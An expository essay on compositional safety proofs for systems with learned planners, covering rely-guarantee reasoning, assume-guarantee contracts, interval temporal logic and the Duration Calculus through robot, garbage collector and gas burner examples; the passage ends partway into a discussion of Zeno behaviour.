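# Compositional safety proofs with timing constraints for learned AI planners

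## What has to be proved, and why it is proved module by module

A compositional proof is a mathematical argument about a whole system that uses only the proven properties of its modules. A module is a separately built part with named inputs and outputs, such as a camera system or a motor controller. The proof for each module doesn't rely on the internals of the others, and a general rule combines the results. Computer scientists developed the method from about 1970 onwards for programs that run side by side and share data. They later extended it to machines that act in the physical world, where timing also matters. Recently, researchers have turned to a harder case, in which one module, such as the planner that picks the next action, is trained on data, so no programmer wrote down what it does.

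### A robot that clears a table

Dongol, Hayes and Robinson use a small example in *Reasoning about Goal-Directed Real-Time Teleo-Reactive Programs*. A robot has to clear cans from a table by taking them to a depot. It can turn on the spot, drive forward, and open or close a pair of grippers. Its front sensor detects whether it is pointing at a can or at the depot. The environment, which can be pictured as people standing at the table, may add, remove or push cans, or pull one out of the grippers. Once a can is in the depot, the robot has nothing to do until a conveyor belt or chute removes the can.

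Suppose the owner demands that the robot never open its grippers while holding a can, except at the depot. This is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. Once the robot violates it, nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. The wording matters because a bystander could violate a requirement that no can ever fall on the floor, however well the robot worked.

A robot that never moves satisfies this safety property, so the owner also requires a can to reach the depot. This is a progress property, meaning that something wanted must happen. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, drew this distinction for software and called the second kind "liveness". For an ordinary program that computes an answer, never stopping with a wrong answer is a safety property, and stopping at all is a liveness property. Lamport treated the two separately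 because they need quite different proof techniques.

"A can eventually reaches the depot" is a weaker property than it sounds, because no finite record of the robot's behavior can refute it. Even if the robot has delivered nothing for a year, a can may still arrive later. The owner of a real robot wants a deadline, say sixty seconds, after which the robot has failed if the depot is still empty. A progress property with a deadline resembles a safety property in that a finite record can refute it, but its proof still has to show that the robot makes progress, and it also needs numbers. For example, if the robot turns through a quarter circle each second, a full turn takes four seconds, and in that time its sensor sweeps across every can that stays where it is. The bound that Dongol and colleagues derive for the whole delivery is a sum of such times, one for each subgoal.

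The words "that stays where it is" are needed because people who keep pushing the cans out of the sensor's line can hold up the robot indefinitely, however it is programmed. Any proof of progress for this robot must therefore include a condition on what the people do.

### All behaviours, and how a proof reaches them

An exact proof needs an exact definition of what the robot and its surroundings do. A state is a list of values at one moment: the robot's position and direction, the distance between its grippers, and the position of each can. A behaviour is a function that gives the state at every moment. Dongol and colleagues call such a function a stream, and they represent time with the real numbers, so there is always another moment between any two.

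The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) begins with a coarser, classical model, in which a behaviour is a sequence of states and an action leads from each state to the next. A sequence preserves the order of events but doesn't record how long the robot spent driving, unless clock readings are added to the states. If a behaviour is instead a function over continuous time, the owner's demands all become statements about stretches of that behaviour. The safety property has to hold on every stretch. For progress, the robot has to bring the can to the depot within any stretch at least as long as the deadline requires.

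Each test run shows one behaviour. Moving a can by a millimetre produces a different one, so a robot on a table has infinitely many possible behaviours, and testers see only a few. Exhaustive testing is also impossible for software without continuous quantities when several programs run at their own speeds, because, as Lamport observed, their steps can interleave in too many ways. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such programs in about 5.5 trillion. Testers will probably miss an error that occurs in only a few of those orders, and it may appear later as one of what Lamport called "occasional mysterious program failures".

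Testers can deliberately search for an input on which the system violates its specification, a method Manganaris and colleagues describe as falsification. It finds errors well, but failing to find one does not guarantee that none exist.

A proof can cover infinitely many behaviours by checking the kinds of step that make them up. In Lamport's example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of fixed capacity and a consumer takes them out. The claim is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Lamport attaches to each point in each program a statement that should be true whenever execution is at that point. He checks that the statements hold at the start, and that any single step from a state in which they hold leads to another state in which they hold. The programs contain only a few kinds of step, so only a few checks are needed, but the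 result holds for any number of steps in any order.

Part of this work concerns the producer alone or the consumer alone, but the rest involves both. A statement about the consumer may be true when the consumer reaches the relevant point, then become false because the producer takes another step. Lamport therefore has to show, for each program, that no step of the other can make its statements false. For two short programs, the argument takes a page. Ten programs give ninety ordered pairs to check, and whoever checks them needs the text of all ten.

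### Why the whole system is too large

Model checking takes less ingenuity, and it works for systems with finitely many states. A model checker is a program that explores all possible executions of a model of the system and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. The difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of modules. A module with 100 states is tiny, but every state of one module can coincide with every state of the others, so ten such modules have 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. A computer that examined a billion combinations a second would need more than 3,000 years to check ten modules and more than 300,000 years to check eleven.

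Berezin, Campos and Clarke (1998), in *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking*, call this growth by its usual name, the state explosion problem, and attribute it mainly to interacting processes running in parallel. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) point out that memory is also an obstacle, because a model checker has to store the states it has explored, which is impossible for most realistic systems.

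Model checkers can sometimes handle a very large number of combinations. Berezin and colleagues report that symbolic model checking, which represents whole sets of states by one compact diagram, has coped with systems of as many as 10^120 states, and they list computer buses and an aircraft controller among its industrial uses. But in some cases the diagram grows exponentially with the description of the system, and the method becomes impractical too. The can-clearing robot's angle and position are also real numbers, so even one robot has infinitely many states, and someone would have to approximate them by a finite set before this kind of checker could start.

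### What the modules owe each other

Compositional proof, which Cobleigh and colleagues describe as "divide and conquer", means finding a property for each module such that, if every module has its property, the system has the desired one. Its attraction is that the work grows roughly with the sum of the modules' state counts rather than their product. Ten modules of 100 states each, for example, have only 1,000 states when counted separately. An engineer who replaces one module has to prove only that the new module has the same property as the old one.

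Cobleigh and colleagues also point out that a component often has its property only in certain environments. Suppose the robot is divided into a perception module, which reports whether a can lies ahead, and a drive module, which moves towards it. Nobody can prove that driving forward brings the robot to a can if the report may be wrong or the can may move. The proof of the drive module therefore states two assumptions, that the report is correct and that the can stays still. A separate proof must show that the perception module satisfies the first. The second depends on the people at the table, and no proof about the robot can guarantee that they will leave the can alone.

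The method needs an explicit condition of this kind at every interface. Berezin and colleagues classify this style of reasoning as a manual technique, because the user has to specify what each component requires of its environment. For the robot, Dongol and colleagues' conditions include accurate sensors without delay, a depot that does not move, and a can that stays put from the moment the robot sees it until the robot holds it. The proof cannot be completed if a condition it needs is missing. But if a condition is too strong, for example that nobody ever touches any can, the proof is valid but useless at a busy table.

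Researchers disagree about whether proving a system module by module is worth the extra work. Lamport (1998) argued against it in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. In his summary of the paper, he gives the usual case for the method, that people master complicated systems by building them from simpler components and should reason about them the same way, and then calls the approach "rather silly". His example is mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a shared resource at the same moment. No single process has this property, so anyone who divides the proof by process must first invent a condition for each one such that the conditions together imply the rule. Inventing these conditions can easily be harder than proving the rule directly.

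The objection is strong when one person has the program text of every process. It is much weaker when different suppliers build the modules, or when one module changes every few months and the others do not. A direct proof in Lamport's style also needs program text for every part, and a trained module has none in a useful form.

Engineers write the conditions down as contracts. In *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*, Cimatti and Tonetta describe a contract as a clear statement of what a component guarantees, provided that its environment obeys certain assumptions. One purpose they list is reusing components that others have designed independently. Assumptions and guarantees can both extend over time. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), for instance, a component may rely on its assumption and must keep its guarantee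 at every time step.

*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a run as satisfying a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee. A run therefore violates the contract only when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. If somebody snatches the can away, the drive module's assumption is false, and the run satisfies the contract even if the robot then drives off the table. A proof that a module satisfies its contract is thus of little use without separate evidence that the assumption usually holds where the machine will work.

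For a robot, a guarantee must also describe what happens during an action. Driving across a table is a durative action, meaning that it lasts over an interval of time, whereas many formalisms treat actions as instantaneous changes from one state to another. One describes a durative action by what holds during the interval. While the robot drives forward, its position changes at a fixed speed in the direction it faces, and its angle and grippers do not change. This description rightly has no fixed end point, because a person may take the can away when the robot is halfway there, and the robot must then switch to something else.

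### Modules that come from training

A learned component is a module whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written program. A robot can use learned components for perception, control or planning, and in each case an assumption behind the proofs described so far no longer holds.

One can work out a contract for a hand-written controller from its program. The robot's program, for example, has a line telling it to go to the depot if it is holding a can. That line shows the condition under which the action runs, and the action's definition shows what happens while it runs. Whoever writes the proof goes through the program line by line, and finds the conditions on the environment by asking what is missing when the argument gets stuck.

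The can sensor could be replaced with a neural network that looks for cans in camera images. The network's program only multiplies and adds, and the same program would run a network that had learned to recognise bicycles. The two networks differ in a large collection of numbers, which training has adjusted until the answers on the training images came out right. No line of the program corresponds to "if there is a can ahead". Nor does anyone have a formula for which arrays of pixels show a can, which is why the engineers trained a network. Both halves of the contract are therefore missing, because nobody can tell from the numbers on which images the answer is correct, or state exactly what "correct" means for an image.

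Designers usually specify a learned planner's task by a reward (a score for good outcomes) or by demonstrations. A planner can have a high average score over many runs and still drop a can in a few of them, but the safety property concerns every run. Manganaris and colleagues add that learned robot policies are hard to interpret, do poorly in situations unlike their training, and are vulnerable to inputs altered to mislead them. Test results from the training conditions therefore give little assurance about the unusual cases, which a proof of "never" must also cover.

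Researchers still attach contracts to trained modules, and these contracts often contain probabilities. *ScenicProver* deals with the probability that a run satisfies the contract, given a distribution over possible runs. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), where separate groups of agents learn separate subtasks, a component satisfies its contract only if it reaches a minimum probability for each event the contract covers. Someone first has to decide on the contract, based on what the rest of the system needs, and then look for evidence that the trained module satisfies it. This reverses the order of work for a written controller, whose contract is derived from its text.

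## Rely and guarantee conditions for programs that interfere (1969–1995)

Contracts for modules grew out of a simpler kind of specification, for a program that runs alone. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, specified a piece of program by a precondition and a postcondition. In today's notation, the Hoare triple {p} c {q} means that if the precondition p holds when program c starts, then the postcondition q holds if and when c finishes. When one line's postcondition is also the next line's precondition, the two lines together have the precondition of the first and the postcondition of the second, and the second line can be proved without any other facts about the first.

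Take a program of two lines, where := sets the variable on the left to the value on the right:

```
x := 0
r := x
```

With the precondition "true", which admits every starting state, this program has the postcondition r = 0. The first line sets x to 0, and the second copies that 0 into r. If another process, a program that runs at the same time and shares the variable x, executes x := 1 between the two lines, the first program ends with r = 1. The triple for each line is still correct, but the two can no longer be combined to prove r = 0, because x = 0 held when the first line finished but not when the second began.

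Computer scientists call such changes by other processes interference, and it can happen even within a line. Hayes, Meinicke and Meiring (2021) point out in *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* that x + x may be odd if another process changes x between the two readings, whereas 2 * x reads x once and is always even. Interference also affects tests. Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024) observe that Hoare-style rules copy tests from the program text into the proof, so the proof of whatever follows "if z = 0 then" assumes z = 0 at the start, although another process may have changed z by then.

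### Checking every statement against every assignment

Tobler and Smith (2026), in *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain*, use a pair of processes in which a third variable, z, keeps the harmful assignment away:

```
A:  r := 0
    if z = 0 then
        x := 0
        r := x

B:  if z = 1 then
        x := 1
```

The claim is that r = 0 once both have finished, whatever the starting values.

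*An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) gave the first general method for proving such claims. Like Lamport's method for the producer and the consumer, it attaches a statement to every point in each process and checks that the other process can't make it false. The statements come from proving each process as if it ran alone. If R is a statement in process A's proof, and p is the statement just before an assignment s in process B, the check is to prove the triple {R and p} s {R}.

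A's proof has the statement "x = 0 and z = 0" just before A's last line. B's only assignment is x := 1, and z = 1 holds just before it. Since z can't be 0 and 1 at once, B never executes its assignment while A is at that point, and the check succeeds. If the statement were only "x = 0", which is all A needs when it runs alone, the check would fail, even though the program is the same.

*Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) describes the Owicki–Gries method as new because it composes the proofs of the processes rather than correctness statements, as Hoare did. This is also why the method isn't compositional. The interference check uses statements from inside both proofs, so it can't start until both exist. If a programmer changes one line of B, somebody has to check the new B against every statement in A's proof again. Lamport later wrote that the method lacks the clean hierarchical decomposition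 of Hoare's. He saw it as a particular way of structuring the proof of a global invariant, a statement about the whole system that every step preserves.

The statements may also need variables that the program does not have. Suppose two processes each execute y := y + 1 as a single indivisible step, starting from y = 0. The result is 2, but statements about y alone can't prove it. Either process may go first, so each process's first statement has to hold for y = 0. Adding 1 gives y = 1, so each process's final statement has to hold for y = 1, and the two final statements together can't imply y = 2. The usual remedy is an auxiliary variable, or ghost variable, which exists only for the proof. Here it records which process has already taken its step.

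### A specification with four predicates

Cliff Jones solved the problem of composition in his Oxford doctoral thesis of 1981 by making interference part of the specification. Jones and Burns (2023), in *Extending Rely-Guarantee thinking to handle Real-Time Scheduling*, say that with hindsight this step is obvious. A precondition covers the starting state but not what other processes do later, and a postcondition puts no limit on the states in between. Jones therefore added a rely condition, which bounds every step of the environment, and a guarantee condition, which bounds every step of the module itself. Hayes, Meinicke and Meiring write the result as

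{p, r} c {g, q}

where p is the precondition, r the rely condition, g the guarantee condition and q the postcondition. Whoever develops c may assume p and r, and has to establish g and q.

One example is a process that removes a number i from a shared set w while other processes may also be removing numbers. Unprimed names stand for values before a step or a run, and primed names for values afterwards. The precondition is that i and all members of w lie between 0 and N − 1. The rely condition is that w' ⊆ w and i' = i, so the environment adds nothing to the set and does not change i. The guarantee condition is that w' ⊆ w and that the step removes nothing except i. The postcondition is that i is not in w'.

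A program running alone would have the postcondition w' = w − {i}. This is too strong when other processes can interfere, because one of them may remove a different number in the meantime. Hayes and colleagues therefore use the postcondition to require that i is removed, and the guarantee condition to require that the program removes nothing else.

The guarantee condition rules out the most obvious program, which reads w, computes the set without i and writes it back. Suppose w = {3, 5, 7}. The process that removes 3 reads the set, another process removes 5, and the first then writes back {5, 7}, which restores the 5. Hayes and colleagues instead use a compare-and-swap instruction, which writes the new set only if w still equals the set the process read. If w has changed, the process tries again. The rely condition also helps prove that these retries end, because under it each failure means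 that another process has made w smaller, and a finite set can shrink only finitely often.

Rely and guarantee conditions relate two states because they describe interference, which changes the state. A statement about one state can list the members of the set w, but saying that no process adds a number to w requires comparing w before and after a step. Jones and Burns suggest thinking of a rely condition as the postcondition of an interfering step.

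They also require both relations to be reflexive, meaning that every state is related to itself, and transitive, meaning that two permitted steps in a row also count as one permitted step, because the environment may take no steps or several between two steps of the module. "No number appears in the set" meets both requirements. "At most one number disappears" is not transitive, since two such steps can remove two numbers. *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore* (2024), a proof for an operating-system kernel, explains that guarantee conditions must be reflexive because a process does nothing to the others until its assignment runs. Hayes and colleagues require the guarantee only to be reflexive, because theirs describes single steps.

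Statements in a proof now have to be stable, meaning that no environment step permitted by the rely condition can make them false. "i is not in w" is stable because nothing adds numbers to w. The environment can remove numbers, though, so "i is in w" is not stable, and the proof of the removal loop's body can't assume it even though the loop runs only while i is in w.

### The rule for two processes in parallel

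Suppose that someone has proved {p, r1} c1 {g1, q1} and {p, r2} c2 {g2, q2}. The two processes are to run together, in an environment whose steps satisfy r. The parallel rule asks for two further checks:

- every step that satisfies r or g2 also satisfies r1
- every step that satisfies r or g1 also satisfies r2

If both succeed, the pair satisfies {p, r} c1 ∥ c2 {g1 or g2, q1 and q2}, where ∥ means running in parallel. The precondition and the postconditions must also be stable, because one process may start or finish before the other.

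The outside condition r is not enough on its own to serve as r1. *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) explains that a rely condition on the pair covers interference from outside the pair, but each process is also subject to interference from the other.

If c1 removes 3 from the set w, c2 removes 5, and no other process changes w, then r is w' = w. Each step of c2 satisfies its guarantee condition g2, so it adds nothing and removes nothing except 5. It therefore satisfies r1, which only forbids additions, as does any step that leaves w unchanged. The same argument with 3 and 5 exchanged gives the second check. The rule then yields the combined postcondition that neither 3 nor 5 is in w'. Every step of the pair also satisfies g1 or g2, so nothing except 3 and 5 is removed over the whole run. Together these facts give w' = w − {3, 5}, which neither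 process could have guaranteed by itself.

The checks compare g2 with r1 and g1 with r2, without examining the program or proof of either process. There are as many pairs to check as in Lamport's method, but each pair consists of two short formulas.

### When each module relies on the other

This rule seems circular, because c1's guarantee depends on its rely condition, which holds because of c2's guarantee, which in turn depends on c1's. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, used similar pairs of assertions to specify processes that communicate only through messages. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, proved safety properties by induction on the number of messages sent. This kind of induction avoids the circularity because each process's guarantee depends only on what the other did earlier.

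*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows with a small example when this works. One process repeats c := d forever, and another repeats d := c. Both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. We can conclude that both variables are always 0, with no assumption left over. If either variable ever became 1, one process would have to violate its guarantee before the other did, and therefore while its own assumption still held, which its proof rules out.

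The circular argument fails if "is always 0" is replaced by "is eventually 1". The first process still satisfies its specification, since c := d will copy the 1 if d becomes 1 and stays there. Abadi and Lamport assume only that d eventually equals 1, but the process copies d repeatedly, so the example treats the two processes as waiting for each other's 1. By the circular argument both variables would become 1, yet they remain 0 forever. A process that never sets its variable to 1 violates its guarantee, but not at any particular moment, so the argument about the first violation doesn't apply. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

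The safe form of the argument is useful in less artificial programs. Abadi and Lamport describe two processes that compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. The first replaces a with a − b whenever a > b, and the second replaces b with b − a whenever b > a. In a more detailed version, the first process copies b into a private variable before it compares and subtracts. This version is correct only if b doesn't change while a > b. The second process meets that condition if it works correctly, which in turn requires that a not change while b > a. The circular reasoning is sound because both conditions are safety properties.

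A rule for combining two modules is unsound if its only premises are that each module satisfies its guarantee under its assumption and that the two guarantees together imply both assumptions. Abadi and Lamport show this by letting every assumption and guarantee be the statement "false". All three premises then hold trivially, because "false" implies anything, but no working program satisfies "false". They also explain that if a contract means only "the assumption implies the guarantee", a module could violate its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if its environment violated the assumption later. They therefore require that the guarantee stay true at least one step longer than the assumption.

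With a deadline, a violation in the second example can be detected in finite time. Suppose each process must set its variable to 1 by the fifth step, assuming that the other does the same. The circular rule is now sound, but neither process satisfies its specification any more. If d is still 0 at the fifth step, the assumption fails at that step. The guarantee must hold one step longer than the assumption, so c must already be 1, which a process that copies d can't ensure. The error therefore appears in the proof of each individual module. An engineer has to give one of the modules an earlier deadline and a way to meet it without help from the other.

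Misra and colleagues proved progress without deadlines using arguments like those that show a sequential program terminates. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) mentions two later rules, one by Stark for liveness properties without circular dependencies and one by McMillan that allows circular reasoning about liveness. Even sound rules may be too weak. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* gives simple examples of true statements about two modules that several established rules can't prove, most of them liveness properties. The original rely/guarantee method had no way to require progress. Jones and Burns use deadlines to add this requirement when scheduling processor jobs.

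### Finding the conditions automatically

The core of Lamport's complaint about composition was that someone has to invent the rely and guarantee conditions. For some programs, a computer can now generate them. Tobler and Smith's analysis describes interference by listing, for each variable, the states in which a process may write to it. For the processes A and B above, it starts with A in isolation and finds that A may change r in any state, changes x only when r = 0 and z = 0, and never changes z.

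This list can't yet serve as B's rely condition, because it isn't transitive. From a state with r = 1 and z = 0, A can set r to 0 and then change x. The list permits each step but not the combined change, because r was 1 at the start. The analysis therefore weakens the condition for x to z = 0. With the weakened list as B's rely condition, it finds that B changes x only when z = 1. This becomes A's rely condition, and a second pass over A produces the same statements as the first, so the analysis stops, having proved r = 0. Its conditions restrict when a process can write to a variable but not what value it writes, so they couldn't express that the set w only shrinks.

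*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* automates the search for an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start, remains true after every step and implies the safety property. An invariant for a large system tends to be long because the steps of every component must preserve it. The method searches for a separate invariant for each component, which only that component's steps must preserve, under the assumption in its contract. The conjunction of these local invariants is then an inductive invariant for the whole system.

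One of its examples is a protocol by which several databases agree whether to commit or abort a transaction. A suitable contract for the coordinator is that it orders a commit only after every database has reported that it is ready, and never orders both a commit and an abort. Under that assumption, the proof for the databases must show that no two of them ever disagree. The method also handled, though only semi-automatically, an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that was beyond existing automatic techniques.

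### A garbage collector that resists the method

The set-removal example comes from a parallel search for prime numbers. In *The Complexity of Interference*, Yatapanage (2026) counts such programs among the easy cases because their processes mostly work separately and interfere only when they record results. A garbage collector that Ben-Ari published in 1984 is much harder. In *Investigating the limits of rely/guarantee relations based on a concurrent garbage collector*, Jones and Yatapanage (2019) concluded that they could not give it suitable rely and guarantee conditions without losing compositionality.

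The algorithm reclaims memory while a program is running. The program, called the mutator, changes pointers between memory nodes. The collector goes through all the nodes and, for each marked node, marks the nodes it points to. It repeats this pass until a pass marks no new nodes, then frees every unmarked node.

Suppose the collector has just examined node A, which points to nothing, and node B points to C. The mutator now makes A point to C and deletes the pointer from B to C. The collector moves on to B and finds no pointer there. Since no new marks have appeared, it stops without returning to A and frees C, which the mutator is still using. In Ben-Ari's algorithm, the mutator prevents this by marking C after redirecting a pointer to C and before changing anything else. The extra mark also causes the collector to make another pass.

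The collector's rely condition would therefore have to require the order redirect, mark, delete, but a relation between two states can't express an order. The collector may resume between any two of the mutator's steps, so the rely condition has to permit a redirection and a deletion each by itself. Because the condition is transitive, it then also permits a redirection followed by a deletion with no marking in between, which is the dangerous case. Similarly, the can-clearing robot's rely condition can require that nobody moves a can, but it can't require that anyone who moves one puts it back within two seconds unless the state includes a clock and a record of the move.

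Yatapanage considers two known remedies. A shared ghost variable can record which node the mutator still has to mark, but the collector's specification then contains details of the mutator's behaviour. Temporal logic can express the order directly, but the proof must then cover entire runs. Rely/guarantee reasoning was attractive because it needs only single steps or blocks of steps.

Her own proposal starts from why the collector needs the marks. She calls a node *safe* at a given moment if the collector will not necessarily visit it again. When the mutator interrupts, no marked safe node points to an unmarked node. After the mutator's steps, either every node in use that has lost this protection must still be reachable through some other node that the collector has yet to explore, or the number of marked nodes must have grown, which causes another pass. This requirement relates two states,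 so it can be part of a rely condition.

The mutator's proof still shouldn't mention *safe*, which belongs to the collector. Yatapanage therefore proves the property of the mutator for every set of nodes. When the mutator redirects a pointer, the new target is already in use, so another route to it exists. Marking the target before the next change makes a later deletion of that route harmless. This argument applies to any set of nodes, so it also holds for *safe*. She calls this rule "Holds For All". The ghost variable remains in the mutator's half of the proof, but the collector's rely condition no longer refers to it.

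The proposal still requires somebody to find the right property, which Yatapanage has done for this one algorithm. She was still having the proofs checked by computer when she published the paper. The check matters especially here because other researchers found flaws in several earlier proofs of the algorithm, including Ben-Ari's.

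## Logics of time intervals (1983–2014)

Time limits are awkward to express as relations between two states. In a logic of time intervals, a formula is true or false of a whole stretch of behaviour and can include the stretch's duration. Computer scientists first built such logics to describe digital circuits and later used them for controllers of physical machines.

### Why sequences of states suit lasting actions badly

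Linear temporal logic, the standard logic of "always", "eventually" and "until" for software, treats a run as a sequence of states. To describe the can-clearing robot's drive to the depot this way, somebody has to choose which moments to include. With one state per second, the sequence does not record a person who grabs the can and puts it back between two readings. Sampling more often shortens the gaps but adds states, and it never removes the gaps completely.

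One could instead record a state only when the controller takes a step. Dongol and colleagues rewrite their robot program in this style, as a loop that repeatedly picks an action whose guard holds and assigns new speeds. If the robot is already driving as instructed, the loop may run several times without changing any speed. The distance the robot has travelled therefore cannot be worked out from the number of steps.

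State-based logics can still describe such systems if the state records enough timing information. *Hybrid Systems in TLA* (Lamport, 1993) shows this by specifying a gas burner at three levels of detail and sketching proofs that each lower level implements the one above. Time is an ordinary variable named *now*, and another variable records the total time a condition has held. Lamport did not expect the language to give the best possible specification of any particular example. An interval logic has such measurements built in, so the proof needs no extra variables for them.

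### Intervals, length and chop

Halpern, Manna and Moszkowski (1983), in *A Hardware Semantics Based on Temporal Intervals*, presented the logic that Moszkowski later developed as interval temporal logic. In this paper, intervals are finite sequences of states. An interval's length is its number of steps, so a single state has length 0. The central operator is chop, written as a semicolon. The formula p ; q holds on an interval if one can cut the interval at some state so that p holds on the part ending at that state and q holds on the part starting there.

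Other operators can be defined using chop. "In some subinterval, p" is written `true ; p ; true`, because `true` holds on any interval and can therefore cover whatever comes before and after p. "In every subinterval, p" means that no subinterval violates p.

With these operators, Halpern and colleagues define a circuit element that delays its signal by m units, meaning that in every subinterval of length m, the input's initial value equals the output's final value. This definition allows a small compositional proof about timing: if A reaches B after m units and B reaches C after n units, then A reaches C after m + n units.

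The state at the cut belongs to both parts. "The signal is 0 throughout ; the signal is 1 throughout" can therefore never hold, because the signal would have to be both 0 and 1 in that state. To describe a signal that changes from 0 to 1, Halpern and colleagues put an interval of length 1 between the two parts.

Some formulas of the logic also work as programs. *Executing Temporal Logic Programs* (Moszkowski, 2000), written in the mid-1980s, introduces Tempura, a language for running suitable specifications directly.

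### Adding up time

In 1991 Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn published the Duration Calculus, which replaces sequences of states with functions over the real numbers. They were working in ProCoS, a European research project on safety-critical systems. In a case study of a gas burner, the project's members had found that nobody had properly studied an essential measurement, the total time a system spends in a given condition.

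*Duration Calculus* (Hansen and Zhou, 1997) sets out the logic in full. A state S, such as "gas is leaking", is a function of time that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The examples below use a burner that leaks from second 0 to 1 and from second 31 to 32.

| Notion | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interval [b, e] | all moments from b to e, both included | [0, 60] is the first minute |
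| Length ℓ | e − b | ℓ = 60 on [0, 60] |
| Chop p ; q | p holds on [b, m] and q on [m, e], for some m in the interval | "leak throughout ; no leak throughout" holds on [0, 20], with m = 1 |
| Accumulated duration ∫S | the integral of S from b to e | ∫Leak = 2 on [0, 60] |
| S throughout | ∫S = ℓ and ℓ > 0 | "leak throughout" holds on [31, 32] |

Here, "throughout" is an abbreviation meaning that the time for which a condition holds adds up to the length of the interval. The condition must therefore hold almost everywhere in the interval, but it may fail at a finite number of moments, which add nothing to an integral. This removes the difficulty with changing signals, because the shared moment at a cut no longer matters.

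### The gas burner

A gas burner leaks when gas flows and no flame burns. Some leakage is unavoidable, because gas has to flow briefly before it ignites, and because a flame that goes out leaves the valve open until a detector notices. Ventilation can remove a small amount of gas. Hansen and Zhou therefore require that, in any interval of at least 60 seconds, gas leaks for at most one twentieth of the time:

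ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20 ∫Leak ≤ ℓ

Without the minimum length, no burner could meet the requirement, because gas leaks throughout any interval that falls within a leak.

The design consists of two decisions. The burner stops every leak within one second, and after any leak it refuses to turn the gas on for 30 seconds. As formulas over all subintervals, these become:

- leak throughout ⇒ ℓ ≤ 1
- (leak throughout ; no leak throughout ; leak throughout) ⇒ ℓ ≥ 30

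The second formula requires the pause between two leaks to last at least 30 seconds, even though ℓ includes the leaks as well as the pause. This is because the formula applies to every subinterval, including those that contain only a sliver of each leak. If the pause lasted 29.9 seconds, including 0.01 seconds of leak on either side would give an interval of 29.92 seconds, which violates the formula.

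To show that the design meets the requirement, suppose n leaks fall at least partly inside an interval of length L. The n − 1 pauses between them last at least 30 seconds each, so L ≥ 30(n − 1), and hence n ≤ L/30 + 1. Each leak contributes at most one second, so the total leakage is at most L/30 + 1 seconds. Since L/20 − L/30 = L/60, this bound is at most L/20 exactly when L/60 ≥ 1, that is, when L ≥ 60.

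The bound is slightly generous. An interval must be longer than 60 seconds to include parts of three leaks, because the two pauses between them alone take up 60. A shorter interval therefore contains at most two seconds of leakage, so the design keeps leakage within one twentieth of the time for any interval of 40 seconds or more.

The proof uses the two decisions and nothing else about the burner, so one supplier could build the detector and valve that end a leak within a second, and another could build the controller that enforces the pause.

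A burner that never turns on the gas also meets the requirement. Hansen and Zhou describe a fuller set of requirements, which Ravn, Rischel and Hansen published in 1993, that adds two deadlines. When the user requests heat, the flame must burn within 60 seconds unless the ignition or the flame has failed, and when the request ends, the flame must go out within 60 seconds. This set also has a different limit on leakage, allowing at most four seconds in any interval of up to 30 seconds.

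### Cutting proofs up and joining them again

A proof about a run of several actions divides the run into one interval per action, treats each interval separately, and combines the results. Whether this is valid depends on three properties of the interval predicates involved. An interval predicate is a statement that is true or false of behaviour over a given interval.

A predicate **splits** if, whenever it holds on an interval, it also holds on every subinterval. For example, "the can stays still throughout" splits, but "gas leaks for at most one twentieth of the time" does not, because a minute with one second of leakage satisfies it but the leaking second by itself does not.

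A predicate is **prefix-closed** if, whenever it holds on an interval, it also holds on every initial part. Dongol and colleagues give the example of a program that accelerates a component to its operating speed. If "the motor starts from rest and speeds up" is true of a ten-second interval, it is also true of the first three seconds, but not of the last three, when the motor is already turning. The predicate is therefore prefix-closed but does not split. "The robot reaches the depot at some moment" is not prefix-closed, since the robot may reach the depot only at the end.

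A predicate **joins** if, whenever it holds on two adjoining intervals, it also holds on the combined interval. "The interval lasts at most one second" does not join, so checking each half of a 1.6-second leak in the burner separately would miss the violation.

If two adjacent intervals each meet the limit of one twentieth, the combined interval does too, because their leakage and their lengths can be added. Any interval longer than two minutes can be cut into pieces of 60 to 120 seconds, so checking the limit for intervals in that range is enough to establish it for all longer ones.

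A rely condition must split for every action to be able to use it. Dongol and colleagues prove that if r splits and holds on an interval where p ; q also holds, then r holds on both parts of the cut. If r is only prefix-closed, they can infer it for the first part but not the second. For example, suppose the people at the table promise to put down a new can at some point in every minute. A proof can't use that promise for an action that lasts ten seconds, because the can may arrive during the other fifty seconds.

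### Switching infinitely often

With real-valued time, a condition could change at 1/2 second, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, infinitely many times before the first second is over. This is called Zeno behaviour. Mathematical functions can behave this way, though no physical switch does, and a proof that goes through a run phase by phase would never reach the end of that second.

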